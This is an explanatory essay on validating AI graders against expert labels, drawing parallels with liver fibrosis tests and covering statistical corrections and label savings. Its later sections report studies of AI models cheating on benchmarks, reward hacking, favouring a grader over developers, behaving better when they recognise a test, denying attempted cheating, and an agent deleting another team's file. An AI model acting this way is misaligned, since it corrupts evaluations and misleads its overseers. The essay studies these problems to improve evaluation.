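The expert's score minus the grader's is +1 for four answers, −1 for 32 and 0 for the rest, which averages −28/200, or −14 percentage points. The grader passed 58% of the larger set, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 14 = 44%. This is lower than the 46% that the experts passed in their sample because the grader passed 60% of that sample, compared with 58% of the larger set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many good answers by chance.

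The differences have a variance of 36/200 − 0.14² = 0.160. Dividing this by 200 and adding the small first term gives the variance of the corrected estimate. The resulting margin of error is ±5.6 points, compared with ±6.9 using the expert labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight to give the grader. On a random sample, all the methods described so far start from the experts' 46% and add a multiple of the grader's two-point difference (58% − 60%), and they differ only in which multiple they use.

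| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin | Expert labels that would give this margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 46.0% | ±6.9 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 44.7% | ±5.2 | about 360 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 44.0% | ±5.6 | about 300 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.51 | 43.0% | ±8.1 | about 150 |

The Rogan-Gladen weight is 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is above 1 for any imperfect grader that beats chance. It gives the two-point difference too much influence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. With the best weight, PPI++ can't do worse than the expert labels alone. But the developer has to estimate that weight too, and Choi and colleagues note that this can add a lot of uncertainty when there are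 few labels.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the expert labels come from a different set of answers. Suppose experts labelled answers from an older model that is right 80% of the time. The grader would pass 82% of that model's answers, so the average difference would be only −2 points. If the developer used those labels to correct a new model's observed pass rate of 60%, prediction-powered inference would give 58%. Rogan-Gladen would still give the true figure, 46%, if the grader is equally sensitive and specific for both models, which it may not be.

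### Choosing answers for the experts

Prediction-powered inference gives a valid interval, even if the grader grades at random, because developers choose the labelled answers randomly. In a random sample, the gap between expert and grader is on average the same as in the other answers, so adding it back cancels the grader's bias. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions only fail to improve precision.

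The correction fails if the developer sends experts only some kinds of answer. In the first example, the grader marked 400 of 1,000 answers wrong, for a raw score of 60%. Experts who checked only those 400 would find that 23 were right, so their labels would average about 6 points higher than the grader's. Adding those 6 points would give a "corrected" score of 66%, further from the true 46% than the raw score. The FibroTest group's review of disagreements with biopsy was lopsided in a similar way, though the comparison is an inference.

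The labelled answers must also not have been used to tune the grader. If a developer rewrites the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the experts' on those 200 answers, the gap between grader and experts will be smaller on them than on other answers, so the correction will be too small. Developers who want to tune a grader need a separate set of labels for that purpose.

A random sample for human review can include some answers with a higher probability than others. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, are more likely to send an answer for review when the human verdict is hard to predict. Each answer must have a known, nonzero chance of review, and the analysis weights each reviewed answer by one divided by that chance. A reviewed answer that had a 50% chance counts twice, and one that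 had a 5% chance counts 20 times, to make up for similar answers that nobody reviewed. Their proof doesn't require the AI graders to be unbiased or to make unrelated errors.

On Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The intervals remain valid even if researchers keep checking the results and stop as soon as they are satisfied, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. This flexibility seems to require many more labels, since a researcher who fixed the number in advance could get a 95% interval of the same width from about 385 random labels without a grader.

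### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that any such method can save at most a fraction ρ² of the expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. This limit holds no matter how many answers the grader scores. For the grader in the table of 200 answers, ρ² is 0.45, so it could save at most 45% of the labels. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the grader is no better than the model it grades. In that case, a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert labels would still need at least 500.

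The proof makes three assumptions:

- Both the grader and the experts give yes-or-no verdicts.
- Experts label a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The grader agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

"No better" means the last of these. This comparison is fair when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For example, on a question with two possible answers, the grader's rate of agreement is how often it would answer correctly itself.

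To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader disagrees with the experts on 100. The grader's verdicts are most informative if it fails all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The 800 answers it passes are then all right, so expert labels would add nothing there. Half of the 200 it fails are right and half are wrong, so only an expert can tell whether a particular one is right.

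The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance within the piles. For yes-or-no verdicts, variance is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. Before grading, the variance was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards it is 0 in the first pile and 0.25 in the second, which holds a fifth of the answers, so the average across all answers is 0.05. Grading therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 44%. If the grader had instead passed 50 wrong answers and failed 50 right ones, the reduction would have been only 20%.

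The same reasoning works for any error rate e. In the best case, the uncertain pile holds a share 2e of the answers, which leaves a variance of 2e × 0.25 = e/2. More than half of the variance always remains, because the starting variance, e(1 − e), is less than e. The saving approaches one half only as the model's error rate approaches zero.

Savings in expert labels were usually smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of the time as graders on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 as a grader on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded one half only when strong models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. It was below one half even in some cases where the grader was better than the model it graded.

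The limit is looser for a grader that makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, it could save up to three-quarters of the labels. A grader might be more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized grader. But developers most need to evaluate their newest models, which are the most likely to be better than the grader.

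### Rare errors and overall agreement

When most answers are right, a grader can agree with experts nearly all the time and still miss most of the mistakes. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found an example in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and for 19 pairs (5.5%) at most half chose the intended sentence. A benchmark's builders would want to find and check those pairs.

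A panel of three language models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But it flagged only 1.7% of the pairs and caught only 11% of the faulty ones, while a single person caught 47%. Approving every pair would have given about 94.5% agreement. The detection rates are rough because only 19 pairs were faulty. On a larger test in Quebec French, which had 112 faulty pairs, the gap was narrower, with the panel catching 39% and one person 50%.

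The validators' mistakes also favoured the models being tested. Tang and Qu found that, among pairs people considered sound, ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on the ones an AI validator flagged than on the ones it accepted. Deleting everything the validator flagged would have raised those models' scores by 5.6 points but hardly changed their ranking.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a similar weakness in 14 models that checked feedback on students' programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

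The table compares the grader that graded the 200 answers earlier to another grader, which has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% on this task. The last column is ρ².

| Grader | Wrong answers in the sample | Agreement with experts | Wrong answers caught | Largest possible saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 54% | 82% | 70% | 45% |
| Feedback checker | 7.5% | 91% | 25% | 6% |

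The feedback checker agrees with experts more often but saves almost no labels. Rogan-Gladen would do even worse with it, because the formula divides by 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, which magnifies any error in the observed rate almost five times. The checker's specificity would also be hard to measure, because a random sample of 200 pieces of feedback would contain only about 15 invalid ones, giving a margin of error of roughly ±22 points.

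A grader doesn't need high agreement to rank models well, either. In one simulation, Dorner and colleagues used a grader that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and the ranking of models on MMLU barely changed. Llama 3 70B, as the grader, was right 79% of the time but badly distorted the ranking of the top ten models. When a grader checks answers against its own, it marks a better model wrong whenever that model gets right what the grader gets wrong, so its mistakes lower the best models' scores the most.

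### Mistakes in the expert labels

Both corrections estimate how often experts would pass a model's answers. If experts make mistakes, that isn't the same as how often the answers are right. Lee and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that people agree or have a procedure for settling their disagreements. Choi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen formula a second time to correct for the experts' mistakes.

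Suppose experts pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If they pass 46% of a model's answers, the true rate is (0.46 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 45%, so their mistakes almost cancel out. If they pass 85%, the true rate is 94%, and a perfect model would score only 90%. Expert error therefore distorts the scores of very good models more than those of middling ones. Dividing by 0.80 also makes every margin of error a quarter wider, even if the developer knows the experts' error rates exactly. By the rough calculation given earlier, GDPval's experts are right about 82% of the time. If they misjudge right and wrong answers at the same rate, the divisor is 0.64 and the margins are about 56% wider.

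Expert mistakes also make a grader look worse than it is, just as biopsy errors do to a blood test. If a grader passes 950 of 1,000 right answers and 300 of 1,000 wrong ones, its true sensitivity is 95% and its true specificity is 70%. If experts mislabel 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the grader's, measuring the grader against their labels gives a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 63.5%.

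Choi and colleagues show how to recover the true figures. Let x be the number of right answers that the grader passes and y the number of wrong ones. Then

Passed by grader and experts = 0.9x + 0.1y = 885

Passed by grader only = 0.1x + 0.9y = 365

Solving the two equations gives x = 950 and y = 300, as it should. They don't test this correction on real expert labels.

The equations assume conditional independence, as Mehta's calculations for biopsy do. That assumption is doubtful here because a fluent answer with one subtle mistake could fool both the grader and the experts. In the example, if their errors are unrelated, the grader and the experts wrongly pass 30 of the same answers. If they wrongly pass 60 of the same answers instead, while each is as accurate as before, the first count rises to 915 and the second falls to 335. The equations then give the grader a sensitivity of 99% and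 a specificity of 74%, both too high.

The developer also has to find out how often the experts are wrong, which one expert's verdict on each answer can't show. Choi and colleagues suggest having several experts label the same answers, or having someone adjudicate a subset of them. But an adjudicator can miss the same mistakes as everyone else. Latent class analysis could estimate the error rates without an adjudicator, but it too usually assumes that errors are unrelated.

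## What carries over from livers to AI, and what does not

Liver researchers and AI developers have worked on similar problems separately, so any lesson applied from one field to the other is an inference. Most of what liver researchers learned about designing a validation study seems to carry over. The clearest exception is that developers train AI models to score well, whereas livers don't adapt to the tests used on them.

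### Measuring the experts first

Biopsy's error rate caps the AUC of any test compared with it, so researchers need to know that rate to interpret the test's results. The same applies to the error rate of experts who check an AI grader.

Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, tested whether AI models help scientists commit misconduct, such as inventing missing data. AI graders decided whether each of 21,600 responses complied with a request or refused it. Three people independently judged 997 of the responses. Pairs of people agreed with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.89, and the main grader, GPT-5.5, agreed with the people's majority verdict with a kappa of 0.86. The agreement between people provides a baseline for judging whether 0.86 is good.

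In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi used GPT-5-mini to grade AI models' answers to questions about medical images. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 193 of 200 free-text answers (96.5%). But the only annotator was one of the researchers and was not a medical expert. The seven disagreements could be the grader's mistakes or the annotator's, and without a second annotator, there is no way to tell how often another person would have disagreed with the first.

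### Accuracy for a particular task

The grader's overall agreement with people in *SciIntBench* hides a large spectrum effect. Each scenario has five versions, four asking for help with misconduct and one for legitimate help.

| Version of the request | All three people agreed | GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% |
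| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Legitimate | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The overall figure was 90.8% because the sample contained about the same number of responses to each version. A sample of only covert requests would have given 78%. Two people agreed about 85% of the time on those requests, so the grader was less reliable than a person on covert requests, even though its overall kappa was about as high as a person's.

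Agreement didn't fall steadily as the misconduct became harder to see. A likely reason is that the most overt and the covert requests tend to ask for advice, such as how to write up an unfinished experiment without weakening the paper. The other two kinds of improper request ask for a finished product, such as a table row with the missing results. A response either supplies the row or doesn't, but advice can partly help with the misconduct. If so, ambiguous responses are the hard cases for a grader, and a developer can't identify them from the requests alone.

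Accuracy also depends on how the developer plans to use the result. Khanmohammadi and colleagues asked when a hospital could accept a model's answer about a medical image without review. They compared several confidence scores, which estimate how likely an answer is to be right. On one set of questions, two scores had almost the same AUC, 0.627 and 0.625. But if no more than 20% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the hospital could accept 2.1% of answers using the first score and 7.1% using the second. The AUC measures how well a score ranks all the answers, but the hospital would accept only those with the highest confidence.

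### Cut-offs and uncertain cases

Liver tests often do worse at a published cut-off than they did in the study that chose it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the same problem in AI. For each combination of model, question set and confidence score, they used half of the questions to find the lowest cut-off that kept the error rate among accepted answers to at most 20%. When they applied that cut-off to the other half, the error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 cases.

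Fixing the cut-off in advance didn't prevent this. With a cut-off of 0.8, chosen without any medical data, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of 28 cases. Adding a safety margin worked much better. For each possible cut-off, the researchers calculated how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the number of labelled questions, and used the cut-off only if that upper limit was below 20%. With the resulting cut-offs, the error rate exceeded 20% in one of 20 cases.

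With the safety margin, experts review more answers, much as a liver clinic sends patients with intermediate blood scores for biopsy. A hospital using one of the three most accurate models could accept roughly half of the answers without review on a set of mostly radiology questions, but none on a set of pathology questions. When the researchers lowered the permitted error rate to 5%, they couldn't accept any answers without review on any of the three question sets, whichever method they used.

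The answers accepted without review may also be the ones that matter least. On the radiology questions, the researchers judged that 14.9% of answers were in the category where errors would do the most harm, but only 5.3% of the answers accepted using one confidence score were in that category. No clinician checked those judgments, and on another set of questions the models did best in the most harmful category.

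The study also supports testing a proxy on new kinds of subject. Some of the confidence scores were trained on everyday photographs and transferred poorly to medical images. The researchers retrained one score on half of 1,000 labelled radiology questions and used the other half to set its cut-off. This raised the share of answers they could accept across all five models from 6.8% to 37.6%.

Evaluators also have to be careful about what they count as a separate subject. Five models answered each question, and a hard question tends to mislead several of them, so the five answers are more like five needle samples from one liver than samples from five patients. If the researchers had treated the answers as independent, one score would have seemed able to accept 26.9% of answers instead of 6.0%, and its error rate would have exceeded the 20% limit.

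### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

The FibroTest group re-examined only the patients whose blood test and biopsy disagreed, which could make the blood test look better but never worse. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did something similar with their multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts on 128,613 answers with those of a simple program that matched the text against an answer key. The two disagreed on 2,682 answers. The annotator checked 150 of these and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.3% of them.

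From this the researchers estimated that GPT-5-mini was wrong on 0.18% of the answers. They counted GPT-5-mini as correct whenever it agreed with the program. If it were wrong in 1% of those cases, its error rate would be about 1.2%, more than six times as high. This could happen because both used the same answer key, so an error in the key would make both wrong.

Their audit of free-text answers was better designed. The annotator checked 100 answers that GPT-5-mini had marked right and 100 that it had marked wrong, and disagreed with one of the "right" marks and six of the "wrong" marks, so GPT-5-mini was slightly strict. It had marked 18.0% of answers to the free-text pathology questions right, and correcting for both kinds of error would raise this to 22.5%. Checking only the answers marked right would have missed most of this difference.

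Auditing a model's passes is even more important when the model can cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that 37.1% of passes on a cybersecurity benchmark involved cheating.

### Training against the grader

The closest liver example of this problem is a drug that improves a marker without a matching improvement in scarring, as obeticholic acid may have done in some patients. But that drug wasn't chosen from millions of attempts to lower the marker, and reinforcement learning is much closer to that kind of search. The model tries many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including those that scored well only because the grader made a mistake.

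The table below uses invented numbers to show how this could undo a validation. In this example, the grader passes every correct answer, and the model gives 1,000 answers before training and 1,000 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 750 |
| Wrong answers that the grader rejects | 270 | 50 |
| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 30 | 200 |
| Pass rate | 73% | 95% |
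| Agreement with experts | 97% | 80% |

The model has improved by five percentage points, but its pass rate has risen by 22. The grader hasn't changed, yet its specificity has fallen from 90% to 20% because the model now makes the kind of mistake that the grader misses. A Rogan-Gladen correction using the old specificity would lower the 95% pass rate only to 94%, far above the true rate of 75%.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that follow the grader rather than their developers. Ordinary tests can't identify such a model, because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader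 rewards finishing the task but OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's described preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Neither version had received safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves.

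The method also gave a sensible result on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to exploit its tests. That version's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results suggest that developers should repeat the comparison with experts after training, and include cases where the grader and the experts would prefer different answers. A comparison on the model's answers from before training can't detect the grader's mistakes that the model hadn't yet learned to exploit.

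Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case it describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using. If a test suite accepts work like this, it will inflate some models' pass rates much more than others', and subtracting the same amount from every score won't correct this.

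A low cheating rate is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated their set-up as a test and chose the users' preferred coding style over the grader's.

Agents can adapt to a check even without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those who hadn't seen any earlier work. A test suite that is reliable for agents working alone may therefore be much less reliable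 for a team.

Asking models whether they cheated is a poor way to find out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the institute's cheating rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could be due to chance, so the newer versions were not clearly more honest.

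### Mistakes that models share

A blood score can reproduce biopsy's systematic errors because researchers fitted it to biopsy results. Language models may similarly share errors with one another because developers train them on much of the same text.

*SciIntBench* allows a rough estimate of how far the errors of two graders from different companies overlap. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human majority on 22.3% of responses to covert requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 23.4%. If those disagreements were unrelated, both graders would differ from the human majority on 5% of responses, and they would agree with each other on 65%. They agreed with each other on 92.4%, which implies that both differed from the human majority on 19%.

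This estimate combines about 200 responses that people judged with more than 4,000 that only the graders judged, so it could be off by several points. People may also have misjudged some of those responses. But a developer who used Claude to check GPT-5.5 would have found few of the responses on which GPT-5.5 and people disagreed. Latent class analysis would have the same weakness, because it treats agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy.

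Graders seem to share fewer of their mistakes when they have an answer key. In the medical image study, GPT-5-mini differed from the annotator on seven of 200 answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on six. Their rate of agreement with each other implies that they shared only two of those mistakes.

A grader can also share errors with the model it grades, which threatens the model's score more directly. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so approving every answer would have been right almost as often. The study's figures imply that Claude accepted more than half of GPT-5.5's wrong answers.

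One explanation is that Claude would have chosen the same wrong options. But Claude may be reluctant to reject answers, or the exam's answer key may contain errors. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having Claude take the exam before grading it. If the wrong answers it accepts are mostly ones it also gave, shared error is the likely cause. To look for errors in the key, they would need experts to check a sample of the questions both models got "wrong".

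Meguimtsop and colleagues compared their two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude, to test whether either favoured its own company's models. The rate at which OpenAI's models refused misconduct was about one percentage point higher when GPT-5.5 graded them than when Claude did, and the rate for Anthropic's models was almost the same with either grader. This is reassuring about that kind of favouritism, but the comparison would not detect leniency that both graders show towards AI models in general.

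### How long a validation lasts

Researchers still use FibroScan cut-offs published in 2005, though a validation can become outdated even in liver medicine. When a cure for hepatitis C softened patients' livers, the usual cirrhosis cut-off stopped working well. But AI models change much faster. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five new models, dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Meguimtsop and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of the versions they tested.

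The work needed to renew a validation depends on what has changed. If a developer replaces the grader, they can test the new one on stored answers that experts have already labelled, without collecting new labels. If the model being graded changes, the developer needs expert labels for its new answers, because the new model may make different mistakes.

A grader that is useful for one model can be useless for a better one. In Choi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 graded answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, with 89% accuracy. With ideal planning, using GPT-5.5 as a grader would reduce the number of human labels a developer needs by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would require four times as many labels as having people mark the answers directly. The comparison isn't clean, because the graders differ as well as the models, but it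 shows why a developer can't assume the benefit found in an old validation still holds just because the grader's accuracy has stayed about the same.

Renewing an AI validation is quicker than repeating a liver study. The LITMUS imaging study took four years to recruit 553 patients. GDPval estimates that each expert judgment takes 109 minutes and costs $86, so labelling 200 new answers would take about 360 hours and cost about $17,000. Several experts could finish that in a week or two, but repeating it for every new release would still be a burden for a small developer.

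### Tasks without a single right grade

A liver contains a certain amount of scar whether or not anyone measures it correctly. The fibrosis stage is partly a convention, because pathologists decided where F2 ends and F3 begins, but researchers can also measure the scar itself. There may be no comparable fact about whether an explanation is helpful or a piece of code is easy to read.

Some disagreement between experts is error, and some comes from unclear instructions. In *SciIntBench*, the people and the AI graders used the same rule to decide whether a response was a refusal. The graders' instructions define a refusal as a response that gives no useful guidance for misconduct, but they also describe a type of refusal that "still provides actionable help". A response that objects to the request and then helps with it could fit either description. Clearer instructions might remove some of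 the disagreement over covert requests.

The grader's disagreements with the majority may also reflect a consistent interpretation of the rule. The kappa between one of the AI graders and one of the three people was 0.92, higher than between any two of the people. When that person was in the minority and the grader gave the same answer, the comparison with the majority counted the grader as wrong.

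Suppose 60% of qualified experts would pass an answer and 40% would fail it, all for defensible reasons. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would pass it 65% of the time, so two such panels would disagree 46% of the time. With a much larger panel, the majority would almost always pass the answer, but that wouldn't show that the 40% who would fail it were mistaken.

A better reference for such answers is the share of experts who would pass them. The grader could then estimate that share instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. To validate it, researchers would collect, for example, all the answers it scored at about 60% and check that experts passed them about 60% of the time. They would also need to check that the grader can distinguish controversial answers from clear ones, since a grader that gave every answer the average pass rate would meet the first check.

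Even with this approach, some disagreements should count as errors rather than legitimate differences of opinion, such as when a doctor votes for an answer after overlooking a wrong dose. Researchers can identify some of these errors by showing experts each other's reasons and asking them to judge again. Disagreements that disappear probably came from oversights, although a confident colleague can also talk someone out of a reasonable view. It would also help to score factual points, such as the dose, separately from matters of judgment, such as tone.

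### Regrading and planted errors

AI evaluators can collect samples more easily than liver researchers can. A pathologist can reread a slide, but examining more of the liver requires another biopsy. An AI grader can read the whole answer as often as the developer likes, and the developer can have the model answer the same question again at little cost.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran their grader, GPT-5-mini, a second time on the same 200 free-text answers with the same instructions. It changed 5.5% of its verdicts, and its agreement with the annotator fell from 96.5% to 93.0%. Rewording the instructions changed 4% to 6% of verdicts, about as many as repetition did. A developer who ran the grader only once with each wording might have mistaken this random variation for an effect of the wording. Averaging several runs would reduce the variation, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that the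 grader makes every time.

Evaluators of AI can also insert a wrong fact into an answer, as Farrow's team did, whereas nobody can add a known amount of scar to a patient's liver before a biopsy. Because the evaluators know which answers they altered, they can tell when the grader and the experts both miss an inserted error.

Planted errors can also test human reviewers. METR gave software maintainers patches that their projects had already accepted, which showed how often the maintainers reject good work. Adding patches with known faults would have shown how often they accept bad work.

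Khanmohammadi and colleagues altered the question instead of the answer. When they replaced medical images with black ones, the models' accuracy fell from 46% to 25%, so the models had been using the images. They then replaced the images with unrelated photographs, such as ordinary scenes, and looked for answers that stayed exactly the same. Confidence in those answers should have been lower, because they evidently didn't depend on the image, but none of the confidence scores that came from training was lower for them. However, these answers were only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the others, so even a good score would have been only slightly lower.

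Planted errors are informative only if they resemble the mistakes models make on their own. Developers also have to keep them out of training, or a model may learn to avoid only those errors. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

### What could take the place of patient outcomes

Liver researchers can avoid treating biopsy as the truth by following patients to see who develops liver failure. AI evaluators could likewise look at what happens after someone uses a model's work. For code, they could record whether a change caused a fault or had to be removed. For medical advice, they could check whether the patient received the right treatment, though patients may ignore the advice and their records are private.

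Public complaints are one source of information about outcomes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. It rates 121 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible, and 1,468 as negligible. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them, so the ratings are themselves automated grades. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't count the times they worked properly. A popular model could attract more complaints than a worse one that few people use.

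Researchers would get better outcome data by following every piece of work, including the successes. They could take 1,000 code changes that had both a maintainer's rating and an automated grade, then see whether the rating or the grade better predicted faults over the next year.

Newer models would probably have replaced the ones that wrote the code by the time the results arrived, but the study could still show whether the grading method predicts outcomes that matter. If high grades were associated with fewer faults across several generations of models, developers would have more reason to trust the method on the next one, provided they hadn't trained that model against the same grader.

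Selection would be a problem because projects would merge mostly the changes that maintainers liked, and rejected changes would have no outcomes to study. Doctors create a similar gap when they use FIB-4 to decide whom to biopsy. Researchers could partly fill the gap for software by running some rejected changes in a separate copy, where a fault wouldn't harm anyone.
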